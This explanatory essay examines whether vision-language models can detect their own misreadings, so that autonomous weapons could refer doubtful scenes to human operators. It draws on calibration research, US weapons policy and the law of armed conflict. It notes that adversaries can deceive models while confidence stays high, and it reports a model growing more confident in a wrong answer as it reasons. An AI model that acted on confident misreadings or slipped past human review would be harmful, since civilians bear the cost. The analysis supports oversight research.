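# Whether vision-language models can recognize when they do not understand a scene

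## The proposal that a weapon should ask a person when it is unsure

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph and ask, "What is this person doing?" Developers apply such models to medical images, navigation and robots. Their wrong answers are often worded as fluently as their right ones.

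An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. No definition is generally accepted, but the law professor Charles Trumbull gives this as the common understanding in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). These weapons typically search for a technical signature, such as the heat or shape of a tank. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a recent example, in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

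A weapon built on a vision-language model could go further and interpret what people in a scene are doing. Such a weapon is close, but GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026) estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on board most drones. It adds that the larger models have not yet been shown to perform reliably under variable conditions and run too slowly for many drone tasks.

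Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue that machines do not understand battlefields. He grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But in close ground combat, he argues, soldiers infer intent from context and behavior, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns. A child crouching by the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He thinks more data and computing power will not settle such cases, because AI computes without judging.

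One reply accepts most of this but holds that a weapon need not understand every scene if it can tell which ones it does not understand, hold fire in those, and refer them to a person. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010), gives a reason why restraint might be easier for a machine. A robot need not protect itself, so when identification is doubtful it can wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. US policy already includes a similar rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement in the intended time to stop or "seek additional human operator input". The proposal would extend this rule to cases where the machine's own confidence is low.

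Ramos and the defenders of this proposal agree more than they appear to. He writes that a system that flags contradictions between sensor feeds might have changed the outcome of his own worst day in combat. But he rejects letting the machine decide the remaining cases alone, and under the proposal the weapon would do so whenever it raised no warning. The proposal therefore depends on the quality of the warnings.

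A drone might film a figure crouching at the edge of a road at dusk. The figure may be hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

### From a picture to an answer

*LRCP* (2026), a paper on making vision-language models more efficient to run, describes most current models as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model connected in sequence. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. The projector converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same numerical format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then receives the visual tokens together with the question.

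*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. An averaging step then merges neighboring patches into 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If the figure at the roadside is 50 pixels tall, the language model receives it as a handful of tokens at most, and it can distinguish a bandage from a coil of wire only if those tokens preserve the difference.

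The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_L$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid \text{image, question}, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training that scores the model only on predicting text, not on reproducing the visual tokens. The language model therefore learns to use a picture to the extent that it helps predict the text. No separate component checks whether the picture contains enough information to answer the question. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may write out such a check, but it generates the check token by token, like the rest of its text.

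### Where a confidence figure comes from

A weapon that refers doubtful scenes needs a number to measure doubt. Researchers get one in three main ways.

The cheapest is to read the token probabilities. Suppose the drone's software offers the model three options: A for hiding, B for injured, C for planting a bomb. The model gives each letter a raw score $\ell_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

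$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\ell_k)}.$$

Scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C give probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%, so the model answers "planting a bomb" with 67% confidence. Ortiz (2026) used this method with five options in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. A weakness of the method is that the probabilities of the listed options always add up to 100%, even if the roadside figure is a farmer clearing a drain, which is not one of the options.

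Free-form answers pose a different problem because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Six tokens at 90% each give an answer at 53%, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one even when the scene is equally clear. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but it does not help when the model splits its probability between "injured", "hurt" and "wounded", where the uncertainty is only about wording.

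A second way is to ask the model to add a number from 0 to 100 for how likely its answer is to be right. This is its stated confidence, the probability of being right that it reports in words or numbers. In a variant used in *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Stated confidence works even when a company does not release token probabilities. But the number is also generated text, and a model can learn to repeat a stock figure as it would a stock phrase.

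The third way is to run the model several times with some randomness and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs return "planting a bomb", the confidence is 70%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this requires extra computation. That is a real drawback for a drone whose model is already too slow. The method also fails if the shadows mislead the model in the same way every time, because ten runs then produce ten identical mistakes and a confidence of 100%.

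Token probabilities in particular become a less reliable measure of confidence in newer models that reason at length before answering. Welch and colleagues found that once the written reasoning settles on a conclusion, the final answer is highly predictable from it, whether or not that answer fits the picture. In one case, a model measured an object at 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and its confidence in the wrong figure rose as it reasoned. Agreement among repeated answers was a more reliable measure in their tests, which covered open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

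### Errors, refusals and referrals

Hallucination is output that states something the image does not support. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) makes this precise by splitting an answer into single claims and marking each one as supported by the image or unsupported. For example, if a model answers "A man is kneeling by the road and burying a wire," the image may support the kneeling but show no wire. The claim about the wire is then a hallucination even if there is a wire under the gravel, because the model had no basis for it.

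Some questions have no supportable answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) counts a question as unanswerable when the evidence is missing or when several answers are equally defensible. The question of what the roadside figure is doing may well be of the second kind. If so, the correct output is a refusal, and a confident "planting a bomb" is a failure even if it turns out to be right.

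Abstention means declining to answer. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on small decision models, distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the model chooses "I don't know" from among its possible answers, which it must learn to do in training. In the second, software outside the model discards any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. This needs no retraining, and the operator can adjust the threshold. Deferral means abstaining and passing the decision to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines the rule as answering when confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$ and otherwise handing the case to a human.

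A system that answers only above a threshold practices selective prediction, and two numbers describe how it does:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases it answers}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers it gives}}{\text{cases it answers}}.$$

A silent error is a wrong answer given without abstaining or deferring. Coverage times risk gives silent errors as a share of all cases, which Welch and colleagues report as generalized risk. For a weapon, an "answer" is any reading of a scene that it acts on without asking a person, even if it only flies on. A drone that mistakes someone planting a bomb for an injured man and leaves has therefore made a silent error. The proposal needs an unsure weapon to ask a person as well as hold fire.

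The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a needless referral. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold rises gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence figure is useful, then as the system keeps fewer cases, it gets a smaller share of those cases wrong. Ortiz plotted this curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos.

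| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 292 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 189 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 |

Silent errors fall from about 70 at a threshold of 0 to 18 at 0.71 and 1 at 0.92. At 0.92, the system refers more than four in five questions to a person. The steps are uneven because the model reported only a few round confidence values, such as 0.7 and 0.9, so moving the threshold between two of them changes almost nothing.

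### Two models that are right equally often

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

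Zero is perfect. Perfect calibration is still not enough for deferral, as a small invented example makes plain.

A model that reads 80 of 100 roadside scenes correctly and reports 80% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero. But its confidence is no help in choosing which scenes to refer to a person. If the weapon refers scenes with confidence below a threshold, a threshold of 80% or less refers none of them, and a higher one refers them all. Referring 20 scenes at random would on average remove 4 wrong readings and 16 right ones, leaving the error rate among the rest at 20%.

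Model B reports 95% confidence on 80 scenes and gets 76 of them (95%) right. It reports 20% confidence on the other 20 and gets 4 (20%) right, so its calibration error is also zero. But if it refers those 20 low-confidence scenes to a person, its error rate falls from 20% on all 100 scenes to 5% on the 80 it keeps.

Model B has better discrimination than model A, meaning that its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B places 95% of its right answers in the high-confidence group and 80% of its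 wrong answers in the low-confidence group. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 76% of pairs and ties in another 23%, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

A model can also rank scenes well but be poorly calibrated. If B reported 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 20%, its AUROC would stay at 0.875, because the order would not change, and a threshold of 95% would still pick out the same 20 scenes. But its calibration error would rise to 0.17. An operator who took "90%" at face value and set the threshold there would let all 100 scenes through.

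Some real models behave like Model A. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small open models on food photographs with four possible labels, using 100 photographs for each type and level of image damage. One of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, reported an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. It was right on 99% of the undamaged photographs, so its stated confidence looked fairly well calibrated, but that confidence had an AUROC of only 0.49, compared with 0.92 for the average token probability from the same answers. This comparison is weak evidence because it depends on a single error. The photographs with heavy glare provide better evidence because the model made about 13 errors on them. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 on those photographs, compared with 0.91 for token probability.

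### Doubtful errors and confident errors

Model B made 20 errors. It made 16 of them with 20% confidence, and a threshold refers those to a person. It made the other four with 95% confidence, and the weapon acts on them. The proposal therefore addresses only the errors that the model is unsure about. If the model gives the roadside figure a 45% chance of planting a bomb, 35% of being injured and 20% of hiding, the drone waits for a person to look. But if the man is tying a tourniquet and the model is 97% confident that he is planting a bomb, the drone doesn't ask anyone.

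The boundary between the two failures depends on the threshold. Ortiz describes a video in which a brown dog holds a white dog down with its paws. Given 18 frames, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly with a stated confidence of 1.00. Given 6 frames, it chose a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.70. A threshold of 0.71 would have stopped that error, but a threshold of 0.54 would not.

No sensible threshold would catch some other confident errors. When Ferdous severely darkened the photographs, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell to 22%, about what guessing among four labels would give, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87 and its token probabilities also barely changed. The models Ferdous tested were very small, and larger ones may do better. But a drone at dusk works in this kind of light, and Madhusudhan and colleagues found a related pattern in much larger models, which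 tend to abstain when evidence is absent but try to make sense of evidence that is degraded or contradictory. The camera's poor picture of the roadside figure is degraded evidence, which is the harder case.

People make confident errors too. On the day Ramos describes, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. He authorized fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A rule of asking for help when in doubt would not have helped him, because none of the information he had gave him reason to doubt.

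### What the proposal needs

For deferral to make such a weapon acceptable, six things have to be true together.

1. A warning signal exists. Some number that the system can compute must separate its right readings from its wrong ones, on the questions the weapon actually faces. Labeling food is a long way from inferring intent. Access matters as well, because the better signal may sit in token probabilities that the model's developer does not release.

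2. The signal works in unfamiliar scenes. Model B's 95% is a fact about 100 particular scenes. A new country, season or camera brings distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use. Accuracy may then fall, and the question is whether confidence falls with it.

3. The signal survives deception. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries, sometimes successfully, and that nobody has outlawed human-operated weapons on that account. Deferral sets a harder test than ordinary target recognition, though. An enemy who can make the model misread a scene while its confidence stays high defeats the reading and the safeguard at once. An enemy can also stage doubtful scenes in bulk and bury the operators in referrals.

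4. The weapon can reach a person in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), says a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. Militaries want autonomy on board largely because enemies jam links, so the weapon may lose its operator in the very conditions that justified building it. It can still hold fire when the link is down. The price is then a bomb that goes off, perhaps under the soldiers the drone was there to protect, and Arkin's point that a robot need not defend itself does not cover them.

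5. The person judges better than the machine. On model B's 20 referred scenes the bar looks low, since the model gets only 4 right. But these are the hard scenes, and the operator may see nothing except the same dim picture. If the operator reads 15 of them correctly, the errors of weapon and operator together come to 9 in 100; with 10 correct they come to 14. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in business, accordingly treats human review as a part of the system under evaluation, with an error rate of its own. Schmitt and Thurnher recall how high that rate can be under stress. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, took them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988 the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack.

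6. Someone can show all this beforehand. The law of armed conflict has its own rules on doubt about who is a civilian, and a commander who relies on a weapon's self-assessment needs evidence for it before the weapon flies. Small tests give little. At the strictest threshold in Ortiz's table the model made one error in 52 answers, a rate of 1.9%, but a model with a true error rate of almost 9% would do that well about one time in twenty.

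## Legal and moral arguments about a weapon that holds fire in doubt

The main treaty rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that governs wars between states. Under Article 50, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law summarizes it, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and the attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

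A civilian who plants a bomb is still a civilian, but the treaties protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The drone would therefore also have to determine what the man at the roadside is doing now. If he planted a bomb last night and is clearing a drain tonight, he is protected again, unless he is a fighting member of an armed group. The ICRC's guidance on this rule extends the presumption of protection to doubt about whether he is taking a direct part.

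The Protocol binds more than 170 states, but not the United States. Trumbull notes in a Lieber Institute article that the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate harm still bind it as customary law. The presumption of protection in cases of doubt was more contested. For years the Pentagon denied in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law contained one. It changed the manual in July 2023, and US forces must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

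The law does not require attackers to be certain, because soldiers act on incomplete and sometimes false information, and the scene at a target can change before a long-range missile arrives. It holds attackers to what Trumbull calls "reasonable and good faith assessments" of the information they have or should have, and does not make them liable for every civilian they harm. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

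### Turning legal doubt into a threshold

In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher proposed applying this standard to machines by giving an autonomous weapon a threshold of doubt above which it would not attack. They defined the threshold as the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back, which is a standard for judging people and has no numerical value.

One way to get a number is to compare harms. Suppose the drone gives probability $p$ to the man planting a bomb. Killing an innocent man would do harm $H$, and letting a bomber finish would do harm $B$. Firing has the lower expected harm only if

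$$(1-p)\,H < p\,B, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If $H$ is nine times $B$, the drone's confidence must exceed 90% before it fires. If a convoy is approaching and $B$ grows to equal $H$, the threshold falls to 50%. By this calculation, shooting the man becomes easier to justify as more soldiers come down the road, although the evidence about him has not changed. The text of Article 50 contains no such sliding scale, though the British declaration comes closer to one.

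The calculation also omits the option of asking an operator. If an operator can look at the picture in time, asking is a feasible way to verify the target, and Article 57 arguably requires it. A commander who switched off a working warning signal to save time would find that decision hard to defend.

The legal duties in cases of doubt fall on people, though, and Trumbull is clear that nobody can delegate them to a machine. A confidence of 67% in the drone's software is information that a commander has, or ought to have, rather than legal doubt in itself. High confidence is no defense for a commander who knows, or should know from the test results, that it stays high in bad light even when the answers are wrong.

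Correctly identifying a target also does not fully settle whether an attack is lawful. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks over 24 hours and may find one in an open field or in a crowded street. It could identify the tank correctly and with high confidence in both places, but only the attack in the street might do excessive harm to civilians. A warning triggered by doubt about whether the object is a tank would not go off in either place.

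### The Pentagon's rule on stopping or asking

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes how often people misread it. In 2021, for example, a colonel working on drone defenses said that a human had to authorize every engagement, but the directive contained no such rule. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

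In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the clause closest to the proposal covers weapons that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Such a weapon must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 version covered only time, and required a weapon that ran over to stop or "seek" an operator's input. The change from "seek" to "obtain" could matter when the communications link is jammed, because a weapon can seek input without getting any.

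A weapon can check a time limit against a clock and a boundary against its own position, but it has no comparable way to check whether it has misread a scene. If the drone is 97% confident that a tourniquet is a bomb wire, it attacks on time and inside its area, and nothing triggers the clause. A lawyer could argue that the drone has still broken the rule, because the limits must also be "consistent with commander and operator intentions" and no commander intends to kill an injured man. But to follow the rule under that interpretation, the drone would first have had to detect its own mistake.

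The clause can more easily cover low confidence. A commander could set a minimum confidence level as an operational constraint, and a weapon that fell below it would have to stop or ask for input. Existing US policy seems to have room for the proposal in this form, although the weapon could still act on errors it made with high confidence.

Other parts of the directive address those errors less directly. Weapons must be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and they must work against enemies who adapt. One of the Department of Defense's principles for AI calls for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", which is close to a demand for self-assessment, but the department sets no numerical requirement for it. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does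 not specify them.

The directive relies mostly on people to deal with unfamiliar conditions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also approve a modified version if its targets or operating environments are substantially different. This review could catch a planned move from desert to city, but not a single strange scene in a familiar district.

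People with different views of the directive's merits agree that the 2023 revision changed little. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls it an inadequate response to the dangers and not a radical change from the 2012 version. Lawfare welcomes the revision as an important step but finds it "substantively not that different from the original". Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said it banned no particular weapon.

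Another revision is pending. Just Security reports that a White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) dates the order to June and adds that the new version had not appeared by late September. There was still no public sign of it in early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

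At talks in Geneva in September 2026, the American and Russian delegations had a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI removed from a draft framework, IANS reports, citing the *Washington Post*. They also removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable. The draft still treats human control and judgment as necessary to comply with the law. In November, a UN conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

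### Whether noticing a misreading requires understanding

Ramos holds that machines compute without judging. If he is right, there may be a reason why no rule could make a weapon ask at the right moments. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To notice that it has misread a scene, a weapon must compare its reading with what is really going on.
2. To make that comparison, it must understand what is really going on.
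3. When a weapon misreads a scene, it does so because it does not understand what is going on there.
4. Therefore a weapon cannot notice its misreadings.

The psychology paper *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) made a similar argument about people. It proposed that answering well and recognizing a good answer often take the same skill. In its tests of humor, grammar and logic, students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves around the 62nd. Critics attribute much of that gap to statistical artifacts. Even in the original figures, the weakest students rated themselves somewhat lower than the strongest did, so the self-ratings carried some information about skill.

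The first premise is the easiest to attack. A smoke alarm reacts to particles that fires usually give off, without checking whether there is a fire or understanding what burning is. A weapon's warning signal could work the same way if something measurable changes when the weapon is wrong. Token probabilities gave such a signal for Ferdous's food photographs with heavy glare, though such a small model is unlikely to have understood glare.

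The third premise is also too strong, because it treats understanding as all or nothing. Someone with poor French can tell that they can't follow a conversation without knowing what the others said. A model might likewise detect that a man is crouching with his hands hidden without reaching a firm conclusion about why.

But a smoke alarm still depends on understanding, because its designers had to know what fires give off. It detects only the kind of danger they thought of, so it stays silent while a room fills with carbon monoxide. Ferdous's darkened photographs were a similar case, since they barely changed the model's confidence. Designers can list dusk, glare and smoke and test for each, but they cannot list every reason a man might have for crouching by a road.

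Some alarms depend less on designers foreseeing each cause of failure. An aircraft with several airspeed sensors can compare their readings, and a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, whether the cause is ice, an insect or a broken wire. The system Ramos would have liked, which flags contradictions between sensor feeds, works the same way. It misses errors that the sensors share. A thermal camera and an ordinary one might both show a kneeling man with his hands near the ground. The pictures would agree, but both would fit a bomb and a tourniquet equally well.

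The argument therefore does not prove that self-assessment is impossible, but the counter-reply leaves anyone who wants to build such a weapon with the hard question of how many of its misreadings produce a change it can measure. A long list of errors caught in testing cannot answer this alone, because testers can only include the conditions they thought of.

### The girl with the goats

A weapon can also make a terrible decision without misreading anything. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives an example in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was with a sniper team hiding on a mountainside in Afghanistan, near the Pakistani border. A girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats, glancing at the soldiers. They later realized that she had a radio and was reporting their position to the Taliban. Fighters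 arrived soon after she left.

Nobody shot her, and nobody suggested shooting when the team later discussed what to do if something similar happened again. Yet Scharre argues that the law would have allowed it, because she was taking part in hostilities and the law sets no minimum age for that. He concludes that a robot built to follow the law of war perfectly would have killed her.

His reading of the law can be challenged. Scouting for an imminent attack is a standard example of direct participation, but the ICRC maintains that attackers should use no more force than they need, which could mean stopping a small child instead of shooting her. Several governments and military lawyers reject that limit. If the soldiers had not yet recognized the radio, Article 50 might also have protected her because of their doubt.

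Under the proposal, the weapon's software would have to determine whether the girl was taking part in hostilities. Suppose it correctly classifies her as a participant, with 97% confidence based on good evidence. The weapon would then kill her without human review, because the software would have too little uncertainty to flag. Better sensors would make this more likely. A drone that detected her radio signal would be more certain than the soldiers were, and so would have less reason to refer the decision to a person.

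A designer could add a rule that the weapon must refer every case involving a child to a human. That would probably have saved this girl, if the model recognized her as a child. But like the smoke alarm, such a rule covers only what its designer thought of. Just Security describes a similar gap. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, and the formation has scattered by the time they arrive. Each drone may recognize a tank with complete confidence, but it cannot tell from the image whether the commander's decision still covers that tank.

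Because a vision-language model takes questions in words, its operators could instead ask it whether soldiers would think it wrong to shoot. Scharre's team seems to have been unanimous, so a model that predicted their verdict well would have held fire without needing to ask a person. But measuring calibration requires an answer key, and none exists here. Developers could use a panel's verdicts as a substitute and refer cases to a person where the panel would split. The safeguard would then depend on how well the model predicts moral opinion, which a commander could not judge from evidence that it recognizes when a photograph is too dark.

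The surest fix is to have a person approve every attack on a human being. Since 2021 the ICRC has gone further, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Either rule would have left the decision about the girl to a person. But it would also mean abandoning the proposal wherever the target is human, because a person would decide every case, including those in which the weapon's confidence was high.

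### Whether a machine can afford to wait

Arkin's argument requires less capability from the machine. He argues that a robot can wait because it need not protect itself. He also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. In his design, a component called the ethical governor checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the law of war. It blocks the attack unless at least one rule requires it and no rule forbids it, so the default is to hold fire.

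Arkin's claim about scenario fulfillment is much less convincing now. He was thinking of systems that apply explicit rules to sensor data. In the tests by Welch and colleagues, the model's confidence in a wrong measurement increased as it reasoned, which is very similar to what Arkin hoped machines would avoid.

His main point is sound, but it applies just as well to a drone flown by a pilot a thousand miles away. The robot can wait because nobody is aboard, which is also true of the drone, and the drone's pilot can use the time to look again and ask a colleague. Not having to defend itself gives an autonomous weapon an advantage over a remotely piloted one only when the link is down, and then it can hold fire but can't ask anyone.

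In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) objects that machines lack the perception and situational awareness that such rules depend on. The law also doesn't define "civilian" in terms a computer could apply. The ethical governor forbids attacks on civilians, but this rule won't protect an injured man whom the perception software has labeled as a bomber. Holding fire when in doubt doesn't help either if the software assigned the wrong label with high confidence.

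Removing fear may also remove feelings that restrain soldiers. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report, argues that compassion is an important check on killing civilians, and Scharre's team behaved as that argument would predict. Arkin can reply that he expects machines to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly, and that soldiers make grave mistakes under stress. That standard is fair, but it makes his case a prediction about error rates, and a robot's indifference to its own survival cannot establish that the prediction is right.

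Finally, a weapon that can wait may still fire, because people choose how certain it must be before firing, and they will have reasons to lower that threshold. A small drone that circles over a doubtful figure uses up its battery and may lose its target. An enemy who learns that drones hesitate over crouching men can tell his own men to crouch. If troops are coming down the road, the duty to protect them that the British declaration mentions is an argument for firing sooner.

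## What mathematics says about detecting one's own errors

### How sure a weapon must be before it acts

Weighing the harm of killing an innocent man against the harm of letting a bomber finish gives a single threshold, above which the weapon fires. The option of asking a person changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong strike costs $C$, a right one costs nothing, and a referral costs $r$, which covers the operator's time and whatever may happen at the roadside during the wait. If the man is planting a bomb with probability $p$, striking has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, while asking costs $r$ either way. Striking is cheaper only if

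$$(1-p)\,C < r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-\frac{r}{C}.$$

This is Chow's rule, which Ortiz traces to a paper from 1970. For each scene, it picks the option with the lower expected harm, so no other rule using the same probabilities can have a lower average harm. If a wrong strike is a thousand times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 99.9%.

Flying on can also be a mistake. If leaving a real bomber alone causes a loss of $M$, flying on has a lower expected loss than asking only when $p < r/M$. With $C = 1{,}000r$ and $M = 100r$, the drone should strike when $p$ is above 99.9%, fly on when $p$ is below 1%, and ask a person in between.

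The middle band is wide because $r$, the loss assigned to a referral, is small. When an enemy jams the link, $r$ rises and the band narrows from both ends. It disappears once $r$ reaches about 91 times its original value, where both thresholds meet at 91%. A weapon that simply minimized expected loss would therefore fire on weaker evidence when it could not reach anyone. The proposal requires it to hold fire instead, so the designers would have to impose that as a fixed rule, because it doesn't follow from minimizing expected loss.

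Chow's rule also assumes that $p$ is accurate, and at a threshold of 99.9% even small errors in $p$ matter. If the drone reports 99.9% but is right in only 99% of such scenes, each strike has an expected cost of $10r$, ten times the cost of asking. Ortiz described Gemini 2.0 Flash as well calibrated on ordinary video because its expected calibration error was 0.018, but that average gap of 1.8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is 18 times the error rate that the threshold allows.

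Confirming such a low error rate also takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, testers must check about 3,000 independent accepted answers and find no errors. If they find one error, they need about 4,700 answers in total.

A drone can have an acceptable average error rate and still make bad decisions. Suppose 10,000 scenes clear the threshold. The drone is right 99.99% of the time in 9,000 of them and 99.5% of the time in the other 1,000, which only just cleared it. It makes about 6 errors, which is under 1 in 1,000. But each strike in the weaker group has an expected loss of $5r$, so the drone should have asked about all 1,000.

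### Doubt in the picture and doubt in the model

A picture taken at dusk of a kneeling man with his hands hidden could show him tying a tourniquet or connecting a wire. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. More training cannot remove it, because the picture does not contain the information needed to tell which he is doing.

Ortiz points to Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, as the limit this sets. For two possible readings it takes a simple form. Let $e$ be the error rate and let $H$ be the average uncertainty that remains once the picture is known, measured in bits. One bit means that both readings are equally likely. Then

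$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\;\ge\; H.$$

Any system will be wrong half the time if the pictures leave a full bit of uncertainty, and at least 11% of the time if they leave half a bit. For the drone to make only 1 error in 1,000, the scenes it decides for itself can leave no more than about 0.011 bits of uncertainty on average.

The inequality also applies to an operator who sees the same picture and nothing else. An ideal model would report 50% for the kneeling man and refer the case to the operator, who would do no better than chance. A referral helps with this kind of doubt only if it brings in new evidence, such as a closer pass or a radio call to a patrol that knows one of its men is hurt.

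A model can also be uncertain because it has not learned something. Suppose the man is a farmer clearing a drain with a long rod. Anyone from the district would recognize the rod, but the model has never seen one. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training examples would reduce it.

Probabilities over a fixed list of answers can fail to show that a model does not understand a scene, because the standard formula depends only on the differences between the model's raw scores. Scores of −10, −9 and −8 for hiding, injured and planting a bomb give the same 67% for a bomb as scores of 0, 1 and 2. If low scores meant that none of the options matched the scene well, the probabilities would not show it. Adding a fourth option, "something else", helps only if the model has learned to raise that option's score for scenes it does not know, and ordinary training data consist of scenes that somebody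 has labeled.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and asserts that language models have no mechanism for estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. This claim is about current designs, and no theorem rules out such a mechanism. A weapon still needs to distinguish the two kinds because they have different remedies, which are to take a better look at the kneeling man and to ask someone who knows the district about the farmer.

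### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks become more confident as their inputs move further from the training data.

Their theorem concerns networks built from linear steps and the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If you multiply all of an input's values by a growing number $\alpha$, the input eventually stays in one region, where each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two options' scores change at the same rate, the gap between the leading score and the rest grows without limit.

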